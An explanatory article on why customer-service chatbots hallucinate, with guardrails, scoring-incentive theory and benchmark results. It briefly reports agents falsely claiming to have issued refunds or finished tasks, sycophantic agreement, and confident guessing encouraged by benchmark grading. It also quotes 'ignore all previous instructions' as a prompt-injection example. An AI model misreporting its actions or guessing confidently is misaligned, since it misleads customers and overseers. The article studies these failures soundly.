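# Chatbot hallucination in customer service and drive-through ordering, and why guardrails have lagged

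## Customer-facing chatbots and the kinds of error they make

A customer-facing chatbot is a program that talks with a company's customers in place of staff. It may answer questions about bills, deliveries and refunds on a website, or take spoken orders at a drive-through restaurant. Companies use chatbots in large part to save money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) that all ten of the largest American commercial banks used them, and cited savings of about $0.70 per conversation compared with human agents. By then, banks were moving from chatbots that pick a prepared reply to ones that compose replies with a language model. The newer kind can respond to far more of what customers ask, but it can also confidently state something false, which researchers call hallucination. Companies have tried to contain these errors with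 checks and limits called guardrails.

### Prepared replies and composed ones

The scripted chatbot is the older design. As the CFPB describes it, the program follows a decision tree or looks for keywords, then gives a preset reply. A bank's chatbot might offer only a menu with "check my balance" and "make a payment." The script may be wrong, or a keyword may trigger the wrong reply, but the program can't generate a new refund policy because someone at the company has written every reply.

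Customer-facing chatbots usually fail by being unhelpful. Customers complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau of "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeated replies that didn't help and offered no way to reach a person. Some systems recognised that a customer was disputing a charge only if the customer used particular words.

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and very little to "of". To write, the model picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and calculates the probabilities again.

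When a customer types a question into a shop's chat window, software first assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will continue. It contains the question, the conversation so far, and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the company that the customer doesn't see. In a support chatbot, it often also contains passages found by searching the company's documents, a step called retrieval. The software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a neural network, a very large calculation whose settings come from training. The network produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually the most probable or close to it, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

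This procedure produces answers because the training text contains many questions followed by answers, and because developers train the model further on hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. But no step checks the finished sentence against the facts or the shop's returns policy. A scripted chatbot says "Sorry, I didn't understand" when it has no matching reply, whereas a language model always has a next token available, and the most likely one often belongs to a confident answer.

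Companies can also connect the model to other software, such as a refund system or a restaurant's till. Jurafsky and Martin call the result an agent and explain that the technical change is small, because developers just add a set of actions to the tokens the model can generate. The chatbot can then issue a wrong refund or enter a wrong order, as well as give a customer false information.

### Hallucination

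A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with material in the prompt, such as a document or an instruction.

An invented shoe shop can show the difference. Its returns page allows customers to send back unworn shoes within 30 days, and its chatbot's prompt includes that page with each question. One customer asks how long she has to return a pair, and the chatbot answers 60 days, which contradicts the page. Another customer asks who pays the postage. The chatbot tells him that every box contains a prepaid label, but none does. The page doesn't cover postage, so it neither supports nor contradicts this false answer.

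PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, reserves "confabulation" for cases like the label, where the system fills a gap with something that sounds right. Most researchers use "hallucination" for both. More usefully, the article points out that an invented policy looks exactly like a real one to a customer who receives it through the company's own support channel.

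Conflict with the facts and conflict with the source usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a document placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. They count this true answer as a hallucination because it departs from the source. They also imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was wrong by late 2024, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches the model's training data.

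Definitions of hallucination vary. Jurafsky and Martin define it as factually incorrect text, especially text that invents people or facts. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), which tests models on real support conversations, also counts outdated information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a benchmark's results depend on its definition, so two published hallucination rates may not be comparable. For a company, the practical test is usually whether the documents it supplied support the chatbot's answer, because the company knows what it put in the prompt but rarely knows what the model was trained on.

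Chatbots that can take actions can also misreport what they have done. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out office tasks through software, includes in its list of hallucinations falsely claiming to have finished a task and claiming to have taken an action that isn't in the log. In the shoe shop, the chatbot might say "I've refunded your card" when no refund has gone out, and the customer may not find out for a week.

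### Four errors that resemble it

Other failures look much the same to a customer. Suppose a man phones the shoe shop and says he bought his shoes fifteen days ago, but the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The chatbot refuses the return and correctly cites the 30-day limit. The speech recogniser made the error, and the language model responded correctly to the wrong input. Jurafsky and Martin note that speech transcription works worse for older speakers and for speakers of African American English or regional dialects. They add that language models tend not to ask clarifying questions, so a chatbot is less likely than a clerk to ask, "Did you say fifty?"

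Now suppose the shop shortened its returns period to 14 days in March and nobody edited the page. The chatbot still answers 30 days. The answer is false, but it is faithful to the source, and a new employee reading from the same page would make the same mistake. The error comes from out-of-date source material, and whoever maintains the page is responsible for it.

A chatbot can also break a company rule while telling the truth. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells the chatbot to give out a returns code only after the customer supplies an order number, but the chatbot gives a customer the correct code without one. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests chatbots against the combined rules of particular organisations, found that releasing restricted content too early was the most frequent failure it analysed, with an error rate of 55.2%. The rate for blending permitted with protected information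 was 48.5%. Researchers who treat every departure from instructions as a faithfulness error could classify the premature code as a hallucination. A separate category is useful because the reply contains no false or unsupported statement for a fact check to find. *SALMONN-duo* (2026), a paper on voice agents, also scores rule-breaking and factual errors separately. Its audit of rule-breaking counts invented prices and procedures only if a written rule specifically forbids them; otherwise it leaves them to the audit of facts.

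The last kind of error occurs when a customer tests the system with a silly request. Suppose he asks a shop's chatbot to send a courier to collect 4,000 pairs of boots from his flat, and the chatbot books one. It heard him correctly and the returns page is current, but there is no rule on quantity because human clerks never needed one. Part of the cause may be what Jurafsky and Martin call sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users too readily, but the booking software also accepted the number. A more determined tester might try prompt injection, slipping commands such as "ignore all previous instructions" into the conversation. Unlike the boot request, which no rule prohibited, prompt injection is an attack on the company's rules.

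### Matching the guardrail to the error

A guardrail is any mechanism outside the model's text generation that checks, blocks, limits or redirects what the model says or does. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give typical examples: a list of banned phrases, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and a monitor that inspects each action and can stop it. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, use the word more broadly to include the model's training and the wording of its prompt, but explain why these are weaker. An instruction in a prompt can't guarantee a behaviour. Writing "Never refund more than £200" in the system prompt makes a large refund less likely, while a payment system that rejects anything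 over £200 blocks it whatever the model writes.

The five errors in the shoe shop arise at different places, so different mechanisms catch them.

| Error | In the shoe shop | Where the fault lies | A guardrail that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 60 days; an imaginary postage label | The model's answer-writing | A grounding check, which tests whether the retrieved passages support each claim |
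| Mishearing | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" | Speech recognition | Repeating the detail to the customer for confirmation |
| Out-of-date source | 30 days after the change to 14 | The company's own page | A filter that keeps pages past their review date away from the model |
| Broken rule | A returns code before the order number | A condition left to the model to observe | Software that releases the code only once an order number matches |
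| Absurd request | A courier for 4,000 pairs of boots | No limit in the booking system | A cap on quantity, with a member of staff deciding anything above it |

A grounding check is the natural response to hallucination but does little about other kinds of error. It would approve the out-of-date answer because that answer matches the page. A cap on quantity would not prevent the imaginary postage label. The remedy for false answers also depends on their cause. Bang and colleagues observe that abstention, in which the model declines to answer when uncertain, prevents hallucinated content but gives the model no new knowledge. Supplying documents does add knowledge, as long as someone keeps them correct.

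Some of these guardrails can also be much more dependable than others. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model able to produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the rule. A program can decide whether a number exceeds ten, but no program can decide in general whether a statement is true. Their proof doesn't show how often a truth check will fail, and such a check may be good enough for ordinary use. But a company can test a quantity cap once and rely on it, while it has to measure a truth check's error rate and decide how much error to accept.

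Many of the best-known drive-through failures are not hallucinations in the strict sense. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes a customer who made an absurd request for 18,000 cups of water. It also describes a clip in which a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the system keeps asking what he will drink with it. The system failed to keep track of the order, but its question asserted nothing false. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions a system that picked up orders from neighbouring cars, which is a problem with microphones and speech recognition. Other cases are harder to classify. When bacon ends up on an ice cream, a video can't show whether the speech recogniser misheard or the model added something nobody mentioned, and only the second would come close to hallucination.

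When no automatic guardrail can settle a case, the remaining option is handover: passing the conversation or order to a member of staff. Handover lowers coverage, which is the share of customer questions or orders that the system handles itself. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, set out the arithmetic for question answering. If a system receives N questions, answers C of them correctly and E wrongly, and declines the rest, then

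coverage = (C + E) / N

error rate among answers = E / (C + E)

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its error rate is 5%. If the shop instead sends the 200 riskiest of those answers to staff, and they include 28 of the 40 mistakes, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate to 2%. A chatbot that hands every question to staff makes no mistakes but saves no work. Coverage includes wrong answers as well as right ones, so high coverage is not evidence of accuracy.

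When staff take over an order, the voice system has not necessarily made a mistake. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a *QSR Magazine* study in which mystery shoppers visited Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. The voice systems completed 40% of the observed AI orders without an employee stepping in, twice the previous year's share. In the other 60%, an employee may have stepped in because the system got something wrong, because the customer asked for a person, or to save time.

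## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

The shoe shop's chatbot told a customer that every box contained a prepaid label, when it could have replied that the returns page didn't cover postage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation for why language models invent such answers. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

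"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors, and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident falsehoods to both stages of training. They argue that pretraining, which produces a base model from a large body of text, introduces errors for ordinary statistical reasons. Post-training, which includes training on instructions and good responses, then fails to remove many of these errors because the tests that developers compete on reward guessing.

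### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until its probabilities match those of the training text as closely as possible. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will generally write some false statements, even if it was trained only on true ones. This doesn't apply to every language model. A program that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random passages from an error-free text. But both are bad at matching the whole distribution of text, which is the goal of pretraining.

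The proof compares writing with a simpler job called Is-It-Valid, which is to label statements valid or false. Half of the test statements are valid and are drawn as often as they appear in the training text. The other half are plausible but false, and each is equally likely to be picked. Any language model can do this job if the tester accepts statements to which the model gives a probability above a threshold and rejects the rest. A model that gives high probability to a false statement will get that statement wrong on the test, and will also tend to write it.

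Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. The threshold is 1/|E|. The result is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement written by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model labels wrongly in the Is-It-Valid job.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones.
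- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements above the threshold and add up the probability that the model gives them. Then add up the probability that the same statements have in the training distribution. δ is the difference between the two totals.

In the proof, 2 × err_iiv is the share of false statements accepted plus the share of valid text rejected, because each half of the test counts equally. Every accepted false statement has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share accepted is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. The rejected valid text is everything in the training distribution that falls below the threshold, and its share is within δ of the probability that the model places below the threshold. Part of that probability belongs to false statements and so counts towards err. The rest belongs to valid statements and is at most |V|/|E|,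 because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these bounds and rearranging gives the formula.

Birthdays show the size of the effect. Each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a model labels 20% of birthday statements wrongly and its δ is 0.02, err is at least 0.40 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 0.377, so more than a third of the birthdays it writes are false. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it labels half of the test statements wrongly, and nearly every birthday it writes must be false.

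The formula gives only a weak bound when there are few wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the |V|/|E| term cancels out the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with C options, which replaces the factor of 2 with 2 × (1 − 1/C). This factor, which is 1 when there are two options, multiplies the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same design could reach.

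The argument also depends on δ, the calibration error, being small. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and base models tend to be calibrated in a similar sense because of how they are trained. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would bring it closer to the training text, so training would normally make that correction. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that probability matched accuracy well on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

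Statements can be hard to classify as true or false for several reasons, some of which developers can fix. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models may also copy mistakes in their training text, and customers ask questions unlike anything in it. The theorem assumes error-free training text, so real base models may well do worse than the bound.

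### Facts that appear only once

A better model can learn to count letters, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the data reveals them. For these facts they replace the misclassification rate with something easier to count, the singleton rate:

sr = |S| / N

N is the number of training examples, and S is the set of questions that the training data answers exactly once, not counting "I don't know" replies. For example, a training text might mention birthdays ten times, with six mentions of Einstein's, two of a local mayor's, and one each of two other people's. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so sr is 20%.

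Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of birthday mentions in the training text concern people who appear only once, then roughly a fifth of future birthday questions, drawn in the same way, will concern people who never appeared. The base model has no information about these people, but if the training text usually gives a date after a birthday question, a model that matches the text will give one too.

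The full theorem holds with at least 99% probability over the random facts and training examples:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and ln is the natural logarithm. For birthdays, |E_c| is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. The third term corrects for chance and shrinks as the training set grows.

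If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0), 100 million training examples give a correction for chance of about 0.015, and the model must err at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, the correction is about 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8%. With ten thousand, the correction is larger than the singleton rate and the theorem guarantees no minimum. The paper's shorthand, that a 20% singleton rate implies at least 20% hallucination, is therefore a close approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate near the singleton rate, which means just over 20% with 100 million examples.

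Company policies are much like birthdays. A large retailer's returns period may appear on thousands of web pages, while a small shop's rule on postage may appear on one or none. The comparison is inexact because the theorem treats each answer as random and independent of the others, whereas many shops choose 30 days for returns. A guess at a returns period will therefore be right more often than a guess at a birthday, but a wrong guess will still sound like a normal returns policy. A model can't learn a rule from general training if the training text doesn't contain it, which is one reason companies put their own documents in the prompt.

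### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could, in principle, teach a model to write "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success so far to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

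"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined how ten popular benchmarks grade answers in subjects such as graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response on a scale from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a reasonable answer that contains a hallucination. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these may sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct.

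Separate tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help much. A model that abstains more often may do well on one hallucination test but lose points on nine better-known ones. Kalai and colleagues would rather change how the well-known tests are scored. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold t, such as 0.9. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

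The penalty makes t the break-even point. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering. At 85% it loses 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, so it does better to abstain. (The 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

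The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both answer the same 70 questions correctly. On the other 30, the cautious model abstains, while the guessing model gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
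| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

The American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have done so too. The less familiar part of the proposal is to state the confidence threshold in the question. If a test doesn't state its penalty, developers have to choose one level of caution, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. If the question states the threshold, the same model can answer freely at 0.5 and more cautiously at 0.9, and testers can check whether its behaviour changes as it should.

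Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for an error should ideally reflect the harm it does in practice, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the application. A single company can more easily set a penalty that fits its own chatbot. Suppose a correct automated reply saves a bank $0.70, the figure the CFPB cited per conversation, and handing the question to staff saves nothing. If a wrong reply costs the bank $6.30, nine times the saving, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a wrong reply costs $70, the threshold rises to about 99%.

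### Why hallucination isn't inevitable

Kalai and colleagues say their theorem allows for language models that never hallucinate. They give the example of a system with a database of fixed questions and a calculator, which answers what it can look up or work out and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound applies to base models because pretraining makes those models calibrated. The same formula implies that a language model that never errs must have a large δ, the measure of miscalibration, and nothing prevents post-training from producing such a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer.

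Customers talk to post-trained models, so a company can't use the formula to calculate its chatbot's error rate. Abstention also has a drawback. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. In customer service, the equivalent trade-off is between making fewer errors and answering more questions. The database-and-calculator system is perfectly reliable, but it would abstain too often to satisfy most people who phone a bank.

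The theory also counts errors crudely. A reply with one false statement counts the same as a reply with ten, and a wrong founding date counts the same as a wrong refund policy. The theory doesn't handle ambiguous questions well either. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about mobile phones, but nothing in the question or the reply reveals the mistake.

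The claim about scoring is harder to assess than the theorem. Guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading. This is simple arithmetic, and it holds even for a model with access to search whenever the search fails to settle the question. But it takes experiments to find out how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this incentive, and Kalai and colleagues don't train matched models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess. Their account is plausible, because a developer who repeatedly picks the version with the best benchmark score will favour guessing without intending to. However, some developers have produced models that rarely guess while most well-known benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, so the incentive alone can't determine how often a model guesses.

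Penalizing wrong answers would also do little good if the model had no internal signal distinguishing questions it can answer from questions it can't. A more recent experiment looked for such a signal.

### A late and weak signal to abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model just before it starts to reply. They studied ten models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models are small by current standards, but their developers publish the parameters, so researchers can inspect every part.

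The questions came from three collections, 1,000 from each. KUQ contains questions with no definite answer. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages, some of which look relevant but don't contain the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, and in the unanswerable cases one of those documents is missing. The SQuAD cases are much like asking a chatbot about postage when it has only a returns page that doesn't mention postage.

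For each question, Nguyen and colleagues divided the possible opening tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all others, which they treated as beginning an answer. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted the highest abstaining score from the highest answering score and called the result the commit-abstain margin. A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. On average, the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases, so the decision is largely visible before the first word appears.

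The margins show that the models' internal values often distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but not always strongly enough to prevent an answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the margin still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma model.

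Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from other words in the prompt, and a block that processes the result further. Every part adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could calculate how much each one raised or lowered the margin.

To find out which parts affected the decision, the researchers gave each one a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They tuned all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they tuned them twice more, first pushing every dial towards on and then pushing every dial towards off. Most dials moved in the direction they were pushed. The parts whose dials didn't form what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, which was small in every model, with a median of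 5.2% of the parts. Parts whose dials stayed on when pushed towards off counted as promoting an answer, and parts whose dials stayed off when pushed towards on counted as promoting abstention.

The parts of the network that promote an answer tended to come earlier. On average, the margin rose through the first 80% of the layers whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When the model abstained, the margin dropped sharply in the last 20%. When it wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then dropped too little to change the outcome.

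To test cause and effect, Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the output of these parts. Moderately strengthening the abstention parts cut wrongful answering from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Strengthening the answering parts had the opposite effect. Multiplying the output of the answering parts by ten or more almost eliminated wrongful abstention, but multiplying the output of the abstention parts by as much as a thousand still left a good deal of wrongful answering.

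Switching off the parts that promote an answer flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This complicates the picture of two opposing groups, which would imply that the models should abstain more often. The models also got much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The same parts therefore seem to contain some of the information that a model needs to abstain well, and a developer couldn't eliminate hallucination by deleting them.

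The information is still usable. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict from the contributions of the circuit's parts whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the sign of the margin alone, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. There were smaller improvements on two collections of questions that the network hadn't seen and on two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. This method requires access to the model's internal values, which a company usually doesn't have when it rents a model from a developer. Some other methods, which train or prompt a model to abstain, don't need such access.

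The experiment covers only unanswerable questions, so it could help explain the imaginary postage label, but not the chatbot that said 60 days when the page in its prompt said 30. It also does not test whether benchmark scoring produced the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues cite the argument about incentives as background, and a late, weak abstention signal would fit that argument, but the same pattern might already exist after pretraining.

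### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly by asking for facts in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. When it launched the benchmark in November 2025, the company made the same complaint as Kalai and colleagues, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models and their developers to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). All but three of the models it had tested at that time were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

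The main score now works much like the proposed remedy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the two count equally, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. The benchmark also counts towards the company's widely followed overall ranking of models, so developers have some reason to care about it. A threshold of 0.5 is low for customer service, since few companies would want a chatbot to state a refund policy that was only 51% likely to be right.

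The company also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is really a guess rate:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers. The rate measures only how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part, when it failed to give the correct one.

The rates for leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before a reply. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

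A guess rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not to 59% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, answering 79% of all questions correctly, and a main score of 67. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly and gave partial answers or abstained on another 9% or so. Its guess rate is therefore about 12 out of 21, or 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

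A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model that declines to answer nearly every question will have one. The third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny compared with the other models. The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

Hallucination rates can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, without a loss of accuracy. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

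In these tests, the model has to recall each fact from its parameters. A support chatbot usually has the company's documents in its prompt, so neither the 59% nor the 4% is an estimate of how many customers would get a wrong answer.

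## How a support chatbot goes wrong with the company's own documents

Language models answer much more accurately when the right document is in the prompt. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. On questions that the game's wiki could answer, the models averaged 24.3% from memory and 68.5% when software first retrieved passages from the wiki. Support chatbots use retrieval to improve accuracy in the same way, but retrieval takes several steps, and an error at any of them can lead to a wrong answer.

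### One refund question, step by step

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop writes, "I bought some boots in the sale three weeks ago and haven't worn them. Can I get my money back?" The shop refunds unworn shoes for 30 days, but it offers only exchanges on sale shoes. The right answer is that she can exchange the boots but can't get a refund.

Someone at the shop first has to write that rule down. If all the staff know that sale shoes are an exception but nobody has put that on the website, the chatbot will find only the 30-day rule and offer her a refund, even if every later step works.

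Software then cuts the shop's documents into short passages, because a company may have far more text than is practical to put in a prompt. Thakur and colleagues split 2,642 wiki pages at line breaks into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters. Splitting can separate an exception from its rule. If the returns page opens with the 30-day rule and covers sale shoes six paragraphs later, the two may end up in different passages, and the first then reads like a complete policy. The second may begin "For these we offer exchanges only", with the word "sale" in the passage before it.

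When a customer asks a question, the software looks for the passages that match it best. Keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a model to turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If the customer writes "money back" and the returns page says "refund", embedding search is more likely to connect them. Keyword search is better with product codes and other exact terms.

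Thakur and colleagues used both and merged the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. In its usual form, this method gives each passage

score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

Suppose the passage with the 30-day rule comes third in both rankings. Its score is 1/63 + 1/63, or about 0.032. The passage about sale shoes comes first in the keyword ranking but 40th in the embedding ranking, so it scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026. If the software keeps only the five best passages and four others also score above 0.026, the model never receives the exception for sale shoes.

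In the Minecraft test, the five best passages included the one with the answer for 91.0% of answerable questions. A company might do worse, because Thakur and colleagues had discarded questions whose answers a more thorough search couldn't find. Background detail can also mislead the search. Each Minecraft question came with a short story about what the player was doing, and the search often returned passages that matched the story but didn't contain the answer. Similarly, a customer who mentions that she bought her boots for a skiing holiday may get the page on ski boots.

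The software then puts the best passages into the prompt, but these may conflict. For example, the search might find both the returns page and an old blog post that promised refunds on everything in last winter's sale. Unless the software includes dates or marks one page as official, the model has little basis for choosing between them.

Finally, the model writes the answer. Even with the right passages, it may add a condition, for example, "You can exchange them within 30 days, as long as you have the original box." Many shops require the box, so the condition sounds normal, but no passage from this shop contains it. A customer who has thrown away the box may give up an exchange that the shop would have made. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* classifies such additions as misuse of retrieved results, along with replies that ignore a relevant passage or use the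 wrong part of it.

### How often answers depart from the supplied text

Some tests give the model the text directly, so search errors can't affect the result. Vectara, a company that sells tools against hallucination, describes one in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) The models summarised documents, answered questions from them or described data. A second model then looked for unsupported content, guided by examples of hallucinations that people had marked. Among the models listed in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, hallucination rates ranged from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

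Results from customer service vary even more. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports simulations based on past support conversations and invented difficult cases. With plain retrieval and two more elaborate versions, between 4.8% and 6.2% of answers contained a claim that the retrieved articles didn't support. The full system, which restricts the model more tightly to official content, reduced this to below 0.1%. A language model graded the answers, and one that repeated an out-of-date article would have passed.

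*K-FinHallu* (2026) gives a much worse figure for a financial chatbot already in service. Human assessors checked 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for errors of any kind. Experts examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. If those 434 are typical of all 960, about 495 answers were hallucinations, or 21.9% of the 2,265 checked.

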